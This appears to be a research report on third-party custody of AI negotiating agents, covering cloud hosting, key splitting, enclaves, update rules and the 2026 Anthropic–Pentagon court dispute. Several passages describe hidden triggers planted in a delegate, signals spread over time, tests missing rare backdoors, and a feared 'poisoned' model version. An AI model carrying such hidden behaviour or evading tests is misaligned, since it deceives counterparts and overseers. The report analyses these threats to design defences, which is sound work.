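Cloud companies already run models in accounts that the developers cannot enter. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the company keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. Poolside, one such developer, says that its models are stored encrypted in such an account and that it cannot see customers' data. Google has a similar role in the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, where customers send requests to a Google address and identify themselves with Google credentials.

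A developer can still set conditions for using a model it can't access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers may use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 only if they let AWS keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. The developer requires this review but doesn't receive the content. A custodian could similarly check a delegate's private instructions on the counterpart's behalf without showing them to the counterpart.

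The messaging company Slack used an arrangement closer to custody between two parties. Slack explained in *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* (2024) that it wanted a leading model but would not let customer data leave its own systems, while most developers would not hand over their weights. AWS acted as a "trusted broker" by putting the model in what Slack called an escrow VPC (virtual private cloud), a walled-off part of AWS's network. The developer couldn't see Slack's data there, and Slack couldn't access the weights.

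Slack later gave up this arrangement. In *Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud* (2026), Slack said that it had to pay for idle machines to cope with busy periods, that new machines started slowly, and that suitable processors were often unavailable. New model versions also reached Bedrock weeks or months before they reached the escrow arrangement. Slack therefore began moving to Bedrock in mid-2024 and had added Google's cloud by early 2026.

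Slack's software now switches to another model automatically when the first one slows down, and users don't notice. This is convenient for summarising messages, but a custodian that did the same would be quietly retuning the agent. It would instead need enough machines to run the declared model at peak demand, and many of them would be idle at other times. Demand for some of Slack's features varied tenfold between busy and quiet hours. If such a peak lasted eight hours a day, a custodian equipped for it would use only 40 per cent of its capacity on average.

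These services show that a third party can run a valuable model while keeping its developer out and its weights secret, but not that anyone can keep a delegate fixed for a counterpart's benefit. The principal in a custody agreement is more like the cloud customer than the developer. Cloud customers write their own instructions and can change them at any time, which a custodian would have to prevent. Even the developer's ability to change a model can be disputed, as in the court dispute over who could change Claude on Pentagon networks.

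### Dividing the keys

When the custodian runs the agent, the counterpart has to trust the custodian instead of the principal. Splitting control reduces how much the counterpart has to trust any single party. One way to split control is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among three holders, any two of whom can recover it together.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting a key in 1979. Its two-of-three form uses a straight line. If the key is 5 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is y = 5 + 3x. The three holders receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14), one each. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can trace it back to x = 0 and recover the 5. A single holder can't, because lines through one point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives no information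 about the key.

Once two holders combine their shares, however, the machine they use has the whole key and could keep it. Splitting a key therefore protects a stored delegate better than a running one. For a running delegate, the holders can approve changes instead. Each holder has a separate signing key, which they don't have to reveal to anyone, and the machine loads a new file only if two of the three holders have signed it.

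Who holds the keys matters a great deal. Suppose the principal, the counterpart and the custodian have one key each, and any change takes two. The custodian can no longer retune the delegate alone, and the two sides can still make an agreed change if the custodian goes out of business. But a principal that persuades the custodian can retune the delegate over the counterpart's objection, as it could with ordinary hosting.

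The two sides could instead give all three keys to separate custodians. Suppose each custodian has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to the principal, through bribery or otherwise, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when both sides want a change.

| Who must sign | Chance that the principal can retune the delegate | Chance that an agreed change gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 10% | 10% |
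| Any two of three custodians | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three custodians | 0.1% | 27.1% |

When the goods in the earlier sale cost 76, the buyer could tolerate a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. A two-of-three scheme would meet that limit, but a single custodian of this quality would not. Requiring all three signatures would protect best against retuning, but it would block more than a quarter of the changes that both sides want.

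The figures assume that the custodians fail independently. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) argues that a system doesn't distribute trust if one administrator or cloud company controls all its parts, since a single malicious employee could read every party's memory. Three custodians that rent machines from the same cloud company may therefore be little better than one.

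### A trial of joint approval

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of joint approval on a commercial model. Google would not release the model's weights, and outside evaluators did not want Google to see their safety tests. The two sides used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a report of the software it is running.

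The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the enclave used one NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which both sides check the signed report before sending anything. Each side then uploads its files and code and reviews the other's code. Either side may black out secret passages in its code, but only if software confirms that they use only approved operations that can't send data out. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

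The trial didn't fully meet this standard. Google's model relied on proprietary code, and replacing that code with open components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators knowingly accepted that they could not inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

Trask and colleagues say that the protection added less than 5 per cent to the computing and that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. A safety test is over fairly soon, but a delegate might negotiate for months, and the two sides could not approve every message it sent. They would have to approve the whole program once and then each change.

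The party that sets up the enclave gets one special power, which is to switch it off. That is harmless in a safety test, but in the sale, a seller could take the buyer's 50, switch off the delegate before it ordered the shipment, and save the 30 without altering any files. The side that has to perform last should therefore not have this power.

### What the principal can still do

Even if hosting works perfectly and the seller can't alter the delegate, the seller could still act through someone else. A second agent that is not in custody could write to the buyer, offer worse terms and claim to speak for the seller. To prevent this, the custody agreement can state that only acts signed by the custodian bind the principal, so the buyer can ignore any offer without a valid signature. The custodian then has to sign each offer and order as well as the delegate's files. Sharif's proposal to the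 Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes a signature over the fingerprint of a model's weights. Such a signature shows who vouched for the weights, but not whether a particular offer came from them.

Signatures don't help if the second agent deals with other people. The seller's delegate might promise the last of the stock to the buyer while the second agent sells the same goods to a rival. If the delegate has promised to treat two customers equally, the seller could favour one of them through the second agent. To prevent this, the seller would have to promise to sell those goods only through the delegate, or put the goods under the custodian's control.

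The seller could also overrule the delegate, for example by letting it order the shipment and then telephoning the warehouse to cancel it. The signing rule helps if the warehouse has also agreed to release goods on the custodian's signed order and refuse unsigned cancellations. A bank could treat payments the same way. The rule works where an independent firm carries out the delegate's decisions, but it is much weaker where the principal's own staff do so. If a government's delegate promises to withdraw troops, for example, the troops will still take their orders from the government.

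Steering is harder to prevent, because the delegate needs some information from the principal. A seller allowed to update the minimum price can raise it from 30 to 79, which makes the delegate refuse almost every offer. Free text gives the principal even more ways to steer the delegate. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not protect against hidden messages in the text that users send to a model, because such text can take almost any form. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, even a stock phrase from a user made agents behave worse.

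The custodian can limit the inputs to a few fields and log every entry, so that the counterpart has evidence if one proves false. Suppose the only input is a whole number from 1 to 100. The seller then can't send a 20-character code that triggers hidden behaviour. It could still have trained the delegate to misbehave when the number is 73, but the custodian can test for this by running 300 practice deals at each value, or 30,000 in total. A second field of the same size would raise the total to 3 million, so each extra input makes the delegate much harder to check.

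The principal could also spread a signal over time. If it can change the number daily and the delegate remembers past values, ten days allow 100¹⁰ sequences, far too many to test. The custodian could limit the principal to setting the number once per deal and clear the delegate's memory of it after each deal, but then the delegate couldn't react to a sudden rise in costs.

### A data centre that rival states both trust

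Two rival states might not accept a custodian on each other's territory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a "mutually trusted data center" for checking compliance with AI treaties. A state would submit a record of how it had trained a model. The centre would rerun a small part of the training and report whether the results matched, without revealing the model. A centre that both sides trusted to do this could in principle also host a delegate.

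Scher and Thiergart suggest that the states might build the centre in a neutral country, limit how much data can leave it, and employ staff who live on site and have little contact with the outside. They estimate it would take one to six years to develop.

Scher and Thiergart's main doubt is about the chips, because a company anywhere in the supply chain could have built in a backdoor, a secret way to read or alter what the chip is running. The two states would need to be confident that NVIDIA, the chipmaker TSMC, the memory maker Micron and many other firms had not done so. Open-source processors are some precedent for designs that both sides can inspect, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. They think the centre might need new chips and years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that neither side fully trusts.

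*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to divide the work in such a centre. The state doing the checking supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can be confident that nobody has tampered with them. The state whose model is inside controls the space around them. It monitors the operators' screens, checks that they don't carry out storage devices, and blocks stray radio signals. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that a state already takes that risk in its own data centres.

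For a delegate, the counterpart would provide the machines and the principal would control what left them. This would give the principal some assurance that nobody could steal the weights, and the counterpart some assurance that nobody could retune them. But a checking centre only has to send out a few short results, while a delegate has to send messages throughout a negotiation. A principal that controls what leaves the machines could hold back the one message that orders the shipment, so a neutral party would have to control the outgoing messages.

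Supplying the computers doesn't rule out backdoors if the only suitable chips come from one side's companies. Accidental flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in relevant security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that rival blocs each build their own version of the processor that enforces an agreement. A separate mechanism would check that the two versions agreed, so a backdoor in one would not work unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the system if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the comparison mechanism.

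Cankaya and colleagues describe a way to record traffic without a shared processor. Their design splits the light in an optical fibre so that each side gets the same signal and can check the fingerprints with its own equipment. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would give both states a log they could trust, but the delegate would still have to run on somebody's chips.

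### Building a third system together

Tim Freeman and Wei Dai discussed a more radical idea on online AI forums, years before language models could negotiate. Two AI systems trying to cooperate may be unable to prove to each other which program they are running, because each could show one program and run another. They could instead build a third system together, each monitoring the construction, and give it control of their resources to carry out their agreement.

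This would deal with substitution and overruling as well as retuning, because the original systems would have nothing left to act with. In the sale, the new system would control both the buyer's money and the seller's goods and would exchange them.

Each side would have to be sure that the other had handed over everything, since a hidden reserve would let it act on its own again. Both would also have to trust the chips, which raises the same doubts as the shared data centre. Observers could watch a model being trained and see its data and code, but that wouldn't be enough to know what it will do, because they couldn't read the finished weights as they would an ordinary program.

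Two firms could try this on a small scale by jointly setting up one agent and giving it control of a single account or warehouse. Neither firm would have a delegate arguing for its interests there, so the firms would have to agree beforehand on how the agent should divide the gains.

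## Updating the agent while it is in custody

A custody agreement may last months or years, and an honest principal will probably have reasons to change its delegate in that time. Someone may find a security flaw, such as a phrase that makes the delegate accept any price. The delegate may make mistakes that testing missed, like charging the wrong tax. A new law may forbid something the delegate does, or its instructions may go out of date when the seller opens a second warehouse. The principal's aims may also change. A firm that wanted to sell as much as possible in spring may want to reserve its stock for regular customers in autumn.

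If the agent relies on a model that another company runs, that company may retire the model, and the agent must then move to a new one or stop. A custodian that holds the weights can keep the model running for longer, but it will eventually have to replace the chips and serving software.

The agent would become less and less useful to the principal under a ban on all changes, but custody would protect nobody if the principal could make any change it called a repair.

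### Why a repair can look like retuning

Suppose the seller reports that buyers have been tricking its delegate with forged payment notices, and asks the custodian to add a line telling the delegate not to ship if a payment looks doubtful. The line fixes a real problem, but it also gives the delegate a reason to withhold goods from buyers who have paid. The seller could later exploit this by making genuine payments look doubtful, for example by having its bank send the notices in an odd format. The custodian can't tell from the line alone whether the seller plans to do that.

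The custodian can read a change to the agent's instructions, but it can judge an update to the weights only by testing the agent. Retraining the agent to stop it making a tax error might also unintentionally change how it bargains, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of bad faith.

Small changes are also hard to detect. If the old version ships 99 per cent of paid orders and the new one 98 per cent, the custodian needs about 2,300 trial orders with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Changes that affect only rare orders are even harder to detect. Suppose one order in 1,000 is very large, and the new version withholds only those. A random set of 300 trial orders has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such order, yet the seller might gain more by keeping the payment for that one order than for the other 999.

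### Commitment against flexibility

Central banks face a similar problem. A bank promises low inflation, and firms and workers agree wages on that basis. The bank is then tempted to break its promise, because surprise inflation would raise output. The public foresees this and expects high inflation, so inflation is high and output does not rise. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, explain that a law requiring zero inflation would remove the temptation but also stop the bank from responding to economic shocks.

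In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause that lets a government overrule its central banker if it accepts a penalty. The government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Overruling the banker is not worth the penalty when shocks are small, but the threat of it makes the banker respond to large ones. Lohmann showed that this works better than an independent banker who shares the public's preferences, and better than a stricter banker whom nobody can overrule. The result requires the government to choose both the banker's preferences and the size of the penalty.

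Mihov and Sibert call that requirement implausible. They also point out that the public must believe the government will intervene in a crisis and hold back otherwise, although nobody can define a crisis precisely. With a delegate, the agreement can set the penalty for overruling as a sum of money, which is easier to set than a political penalty. The two sides would still have to estimate how much the principal could gain from retuning.

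*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) examines how much choice to leave people who expect both new information and temptation. In its main example, a person decides how much money to spend and how much to save. In advance, the person values spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure satisfaction and θ is how much the person turns out to need the money when the time comes to choose. At that time, the person values the same choice at θU(c) + βW(k), where a β below 1 means that the future counts for less than the person had planned. Only the person knows θ, so nobody else can tell a real need from temptation.

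It would be best to leave the person free to choose if there were no temptation, and to fix everything in advance if no new information could arrive. When both matter, Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving that binds the people who most want to spend. Leaving people completely free above that minimum is best only if needs don't become rare too quickly as they get larger. When β is 0.8, for instance, a need that is 1 per cent larger can be at most about 6 per cent less common.

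The same reasoning can set a limit on how late a seller may deliver. Suppose the seller can change the delivery time in its delegate's settings, and only the seller knows how long it really needs. Suppose also that sellers' real needs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, that without a limit each would take 25 per cent longer than it needed, and that the harm from a wrong delivery time grows with the square of the error. The best limit is then about 8.3 days, which is the average need of the sellers it constrains, those who need more than 6.7 days. If sellers would instead take 50 per cent longer than they needed, the best limit would fall to 7.5 days, even though some sellers really do need 10.

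When only two levels of need are possible and the temptation is large compared with the difference between them, the best rule leaves no choice. This suggests that the agreement should fix the promises the seller would most like to escape, such as shipping after payment, and leave some freedom over settings like delivery times.

This model assumes that nobody can check the person's reasons. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds a check that always reveals the true need but uses resources. If it uses few enough, the best rule lets people choose freely up to a limit and ask for a check when they need to go well beyond it. Some firms do this with their salespeople, who can offer small discounts freely but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones.

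Halac and Yared find that checking every request is never best, even when checks cost little. When checks cost more, it may be better to check only middling requests, but that works only if whoever sets the rule can commit to decisions that will look wasteful later. Unlike the check in this model, a custodian's tests are sometimes wrong, so the result applies best to reasons the custodian can easily confirm, such as a new tax law, and less well to a seller's claim that its costs have risen.

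### Asking the counterpart to agree

The counterpart is best protected if the custodian can make no change without the counterpart's consent, but most of the cost of this rule falls on the principal. Suppose the principal is a seller, and a defect in its agent will cost it 50 over the rest of the agreement. A buyer with a veto can demand almost 50 for agreeing to the repair, even if the defect doesn't affect the buyer.

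Getting every buyer to agree to an update becomes harder as the number of buyers grows. If ten buyers must agree and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, all ten will agree only about 60 per cent of the time. The custody agreement could let a majority decide or treat silence as consent, but some buyers would then be bound by changes they never accepted.

Asking a buyer to consent to a fix can also be dangerous. If the request reveals that a certain phrase makes the delegate accept any price, the buyer could use the phrase before the custodian applies the fix.

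Consent works best when the principal's aims have changed. If a seller no longer wants its delegate to treat two customers equally, the custodian cannot test whether the change is acceptable and has to ask the customers. If they refuse, the seller may want to take the delegate back.

### Notice and delay

The principal could instead announce a change some time before the custodian installs it. Suppose the principal is a seller who must give ten days' notice, and the delegate always ships within ten days of payment. The old version will then ship every order paid for before the announcement, and anyone who pays later knows that a change is coming. The seller can therefore no longer take payment from an unsuspecting buyer and then retune the delegate not to ship.

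This protection means the seller has to live with the defect for longer. If the defect costs 2 a day, ten days' notice costs 20. The defect may also harm buyers during that time, and they have to watch for announcements and decide whether to keep dealing with the delegate.

The custodian could shorten the delay by running both versions together. The old version would finish the paid orders while the new one took all new orders. The seller would pay for more computing for ten days, but most of its business would get the repair immediately. Both versions would have to use the same stock records, or they might sell the same goods twice.

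Notice gives less protection when a promise has no natural end. A customer who has built its business around a year of equal treatment gains little from ten days' notice that it will stop. For such promises, the notice period must give the counterpart time to make other arrangements.

Notice of a security repair should also include very little detail. An announcement that the custodian will update the serving software on the 14th gives buyers enough information to plan, and gives a thief less than a description of the flaw would.

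### Changes agreed in advance

The two sides can approve some changes before anyone needs them. The United States already allows this for AI medical devices. A device's maker normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which would be a heavy burden for a maker that regularly retrains its software. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker does not need a new application for each change it covers, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

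The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which describes them as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
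- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

In the 2024 version, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type and accepting images from another make of scanner. Changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

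A plan for the seller's delegate might look like this:

| Planned change | Test before installation | Result that blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| New tax rate | 300 invoices with known correct totals | Any wrong total |
| Connection to a second warehouse | 300 paid orders, half of them for goods in the new warehouse | Any order that doesn't ship |
| Security patch for the serving software | 1,000 trial negotiations with each version | Any missed shipment, or a shift in average price beyond an agreed margin |

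The seller has to write the plan and pay for the tests, but can then make routine repairs without delay. Buyers have to read the plan carefully once, and they bear the risk that it allows too much. For example, a line such as "improvements to the handling of payments" would cover many changes besides the one about doubtful payments.

The plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw. Under the FDA's approach, a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, as will most changes to the plan itself. A custody agreement needs the same rule for changes to the plan, because a seller that could rewrite the plan alone could authorise any change to the agent.

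The maker of a medical device tests each change itself and keeps the records, and the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate. The FDA can rely on legal penalties, since a device that departs from its plan would generally be illegal to sell and could be seized. A custodian has no such powers, and a seller may profit directly from a delegate that fails, so the custodian should run the tests itself.

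The FDA will also consider plans under which the software updates itself, and suggests that makers limit what those updates can change. A delegate that adjusts its prices after every deal could work within similar limits. The custodian would test the delegate at those limits and block any adjustment beyond them.

### Emergency repairs

Some flaws need to be repaired without waiting for notice or consent. If a thief is draining the seller's account through the agent, the custodian should be able to install a repair immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. Until the review is finished, the other party bears most of the risk, because the seller could claim a false emergency to retune the agent for that period.

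The agreement therefore has to define an emergency. Britain lets its Treasury give instructions to the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and Mihov and Sibert warn that a government could use such a vague phrase when circumstances are not extreme. Halac and Yared describe how Germany tightened its rule on public borrowing. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, it has been allowed to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside its control and has a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve the exception and a plan to repay the extra borrowing.

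A custody agreement could similarly require an event that the seller didn't cause and the custodian can confirm, such as a theft in progress or a security warning from the maker of the serving software. The Treasury's power to instruct the Bank lasts only for a limited time, and an emergency repair could also expire unless the reviewers approve it. The custodian should install the repair itself, because a seller with emergency access to the machines could change anything. (Who can install updates also matters in the court dispute over Claude on Pentagon networks.)

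The seller could also post a bond and lose it if reviewers find that the repair was really a retuning. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of retunings, any bond above 37.5 would deter a seller that stands to gain 30 from one paid order. With a bond of 40, and reviewers who wrongly condemn 5 per cent of honest repairs, each honest emergency repair would cost the seller 2 on average, far less than the 20 it would lose by giving notice. The bond depends on reviewers being right most of the time.

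For central banks, Mihov and Sibert propose a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and whose leanings nobody knows. In their model, a new member who favours inflation often votes against it when the economic shock is small, to gain a reputation for toughness, but is more likely to support it when the shock is large. A panel reviewing updates to the agent, if its members also served overlapping terms, might likewise be strict about small problems and lenient about serious ones. But the comparison is loose because the reviewers of a delegate would not gain from surprising buyers later.

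### Paying to make a change

The seller could instead buy the right to change the delegate at any time, without giving a reason. Banks similarly let customers withdraw money early from a fixed-term account for a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov use the saving model of Amador and colleagues to show that such penalties can be part of the best contract, even though they look wasteful when the customer signs.

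Suppose the custody agreement has ten days left and the fee for a change is 35. With one paid order open, retuning the delegate would gain the seller 30, so it isn't worth the fee. A defect that costs 2 a day will cost 20 by the end of the agreement, so the seller leaves it unrepaired. If the defect costs 5 a day, or 50 in total, the seller pays the fee to repair it and saves 15.

The fee therefore separates serious defects from minor ones without anyone having to judge the seller's reasons, but only by what the defects cost the seller. If a defect costs the seller 20 and its buyers 60, the seller won't pay 35 to repair it. The buyers would then do better to consent to the repair.

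Letting one payment cover any change creates a more serious problem. A seller whose defect costs 20 could pay the fee of 35, then both repair the defect and retune the delegate, for a gain of 50. The fee alone deters retuning only if the seller has no defect worth more than 5 to repair. To prevent this, the custodian could test the change even though the seller has paid for it, or have the old version finish the paid orders.

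Who receives the fee also matters. If it goes to the buyer, a buyer who pays 50 and never gets the goods loses only 15, and a fee of 50 would refund the buyer in full. If the custodian kept the fee, it would earn more by allowing more changes.

The fee must rise with the number of paid orders still open. With ten open orders, retuning gains the seller 300, so a fee of 35 would not deter the seller. A fee of 35 per open order, 350 in total, would, but it would also discourage the repair of any defect that costs the seller less than 350. A custodian that runs the delegate can count the open orders from its own payment log, whereas one that only stores a copy would need figures from the seller or its bank.

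If the agreement offers both notice and a paid change, the seller can choose whichever is cheaper:

| Daily cost of the defect | Cost of ten days' notice | Fee with one open order | Fee with ten open orders | Seller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 350 | Notice in both cases |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 350 | Fee with one order, notice with ten |
| 40 | 400 | 35 | 350 | Fee in both cases |

The cost of notice depends on the defect, while the fee depends on how much the seller could take from its buyers. For a busy delegate with a moderate defect, notice will usually be cheaper than the fee. But a defect that affects every order costs more as orders increase, which makes the fee more attractive.

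### What the custodian should test

Before any of these changes takes effect, the custodian should compare the fingerprints of the old and new files to confirm that the principal changed only what it declared. If the principal declares a tax update but the weights have changed too, it should explain why.

The custodian should then try to reproduce the defect. If the seller claims that the delegate charges the wrong tax, the custodian should run both versions through trial deals and check that only the old one makes the error. If the old version doesn't make it, the seller may simply be mistaken, but the custodian still has no reason to install the change as a repair.

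The custodian should also repeat the acceptance tests for every promise the delegate has made, including promises that the change isn't supposed to affect. Because the cases that matter most may be rare, it should add extra trial orders of the kinds where the principal would gain most from a failure, such as very large orders or orders in the last week of an agreement. To test the line about doubtful payments, it could send genuine payment notices in many formats and see whether the delegate still ships.

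The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the most recent version. This matters even more for a delegate, because a principal could retune it in small steps. If the custodian allows the shipping rate to fall by up to one percentage point per update and compares each version only with the one before it, five updates could lower the rate by five points. That is all the risk a buyer could accept when paying 76 for goods worth 80.

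A seller could also get a bad update through by submitting it repeatedly. A version that withholds one shipment in 100 will usually fail a set of 300 trial orders, but if the seller can submit it 20 times, it has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once. The FDA allows a maker to retest if it finds that a failure's cause was unrelated to the planned change. A custodian could likewise allow a retest after a power cut, for example, but should otherwise count every failed attempt against the update.

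### What the counterpart should learn

The FDA recommends telling users that a device has a change plan, what the maker has changed under that plan, and how the device now performs. The maker can leave out trade secrets. A custodian could similarly give the counterpart the date of each update, the parts of the delegate that changed, the procedure that allowed the change, and the new fingerprints. It should also report how many trial orders it ran and how many the delegate failed to ship.

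Some test results would reveal too much. For example, the average price in trial negotiations could help a buyer guess the seller's minimum price, so the custodian should report only whether the average stayed within the agreed margin.

Even the timing of a change can reveal private information. If the custodian announces that the seller changed its minimum price on a day when the market fell, buyers will guess that the minimum is now lower. The custodian can avoid this by keeping separate fingerprints for the public and private parts of the agent. Each day it would add a new random string to the private part and publish that part's new fingerprint, whether or not the seller had changed anything. Buyers couldn't tell when a private number changed, but in a dispute an auditor could still check which number applied on a given day.

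The counterpart also shouldn't choose what the custodian tests for. If a buyer could keep asking whether the minimum price was above some number, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find a price that was a whole number from 1 to 100. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions and pass marks before the first update.

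## The court dispute over who could change Claude on Pentagon networks

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) went to court, partly over whether Anthropic could change its Claude models once they were running on the department's systems. The case is the closest so far to a real test of whether third-party hosting creates trust. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even though the company had no access to the running models. One court set that designation aside, and another upheld a parallel one made under a different law.

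### How the hosting worked

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest account of the arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The order relies mainly on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, which the government did not dispute.

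Anthropic trained each model and supplied it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then tested it by giving it prompts that resembled real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests, and the model went into service only after the department approved it.

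From then on the model stayed as it was. Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down, and could not see what the department's staff typed into it. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't patch the model, so to change anything it had to train a new one, which went through the same tests before replacing the old one.

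This arrangement locked the developer out of the hosted model, included an acceptance test, and required the user to approve every update. A custodian that wanted to keep a delegate's weights fixed would need much the same controls.

The department seems to have been content with the arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The California court found that the department's records did not mention a supply-chain risk until the two sides' disagreement became public. Hosting may be only part of the reason, since the department had also examined the company itself.

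### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

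On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March and told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

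Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the justification in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He said the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

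### How the government's case changed

The government soon gave up the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. On 17 March, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's next statement, a week later, covered only the risk in new versions of Claude. In a later filing, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

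Their remaining fear was that Anthropic would "poison" a future version by secretly training it to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments. This is technically possible because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare signal. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

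After Anthropic explained who could reach the running model, the government stopped defending its claim about that model. This is some evidence that hosting helps, but it doesn't prove that officials felt any safer, because lawyers also drop weak claims for tactical reasons.

The explanation also came too late to prevent the dispute. In the California court's view, the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had asked before acting. The department made this mistake even though the models were running on its own systems. A counterpart that has never seen the custodian's machines could make a similar mistake, so the custodian should tell it at the start exactly who can change what.

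### The California ruling

The California case concerned a designation under a 2010 law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. The California court read this as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had insisted openly on its contract terms, and the court saw no articulable reason to suspect that the company would turn to secret sabotage.

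The court was not persuaded by the fear about future versions, because the department tested each version and the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted weakness. The department also decided when to put a new version into service, so suspicion about future versions was not an emergency that excused acting without notice.

The first answer depends on who had to supply the evidence. The court found only that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that the tests were good enough, not that they would catch every hidden change. A buyer deciding whether to pay in advance, however, can refuse if nobody can show that the tests would catch a retuned delegate.

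The court also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. It thought the stated security reasons looked like a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

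If the court was right that the officials' stated reason was a pretext, the case is weaker evidence about custody, because better hosting could not have reassured officials whose real complaint was that Anthropic had criticised them in public.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at some length.

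Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, locking Anthropic out of the current model was not enough, because the department would eventually need a newer one from Anthropic.

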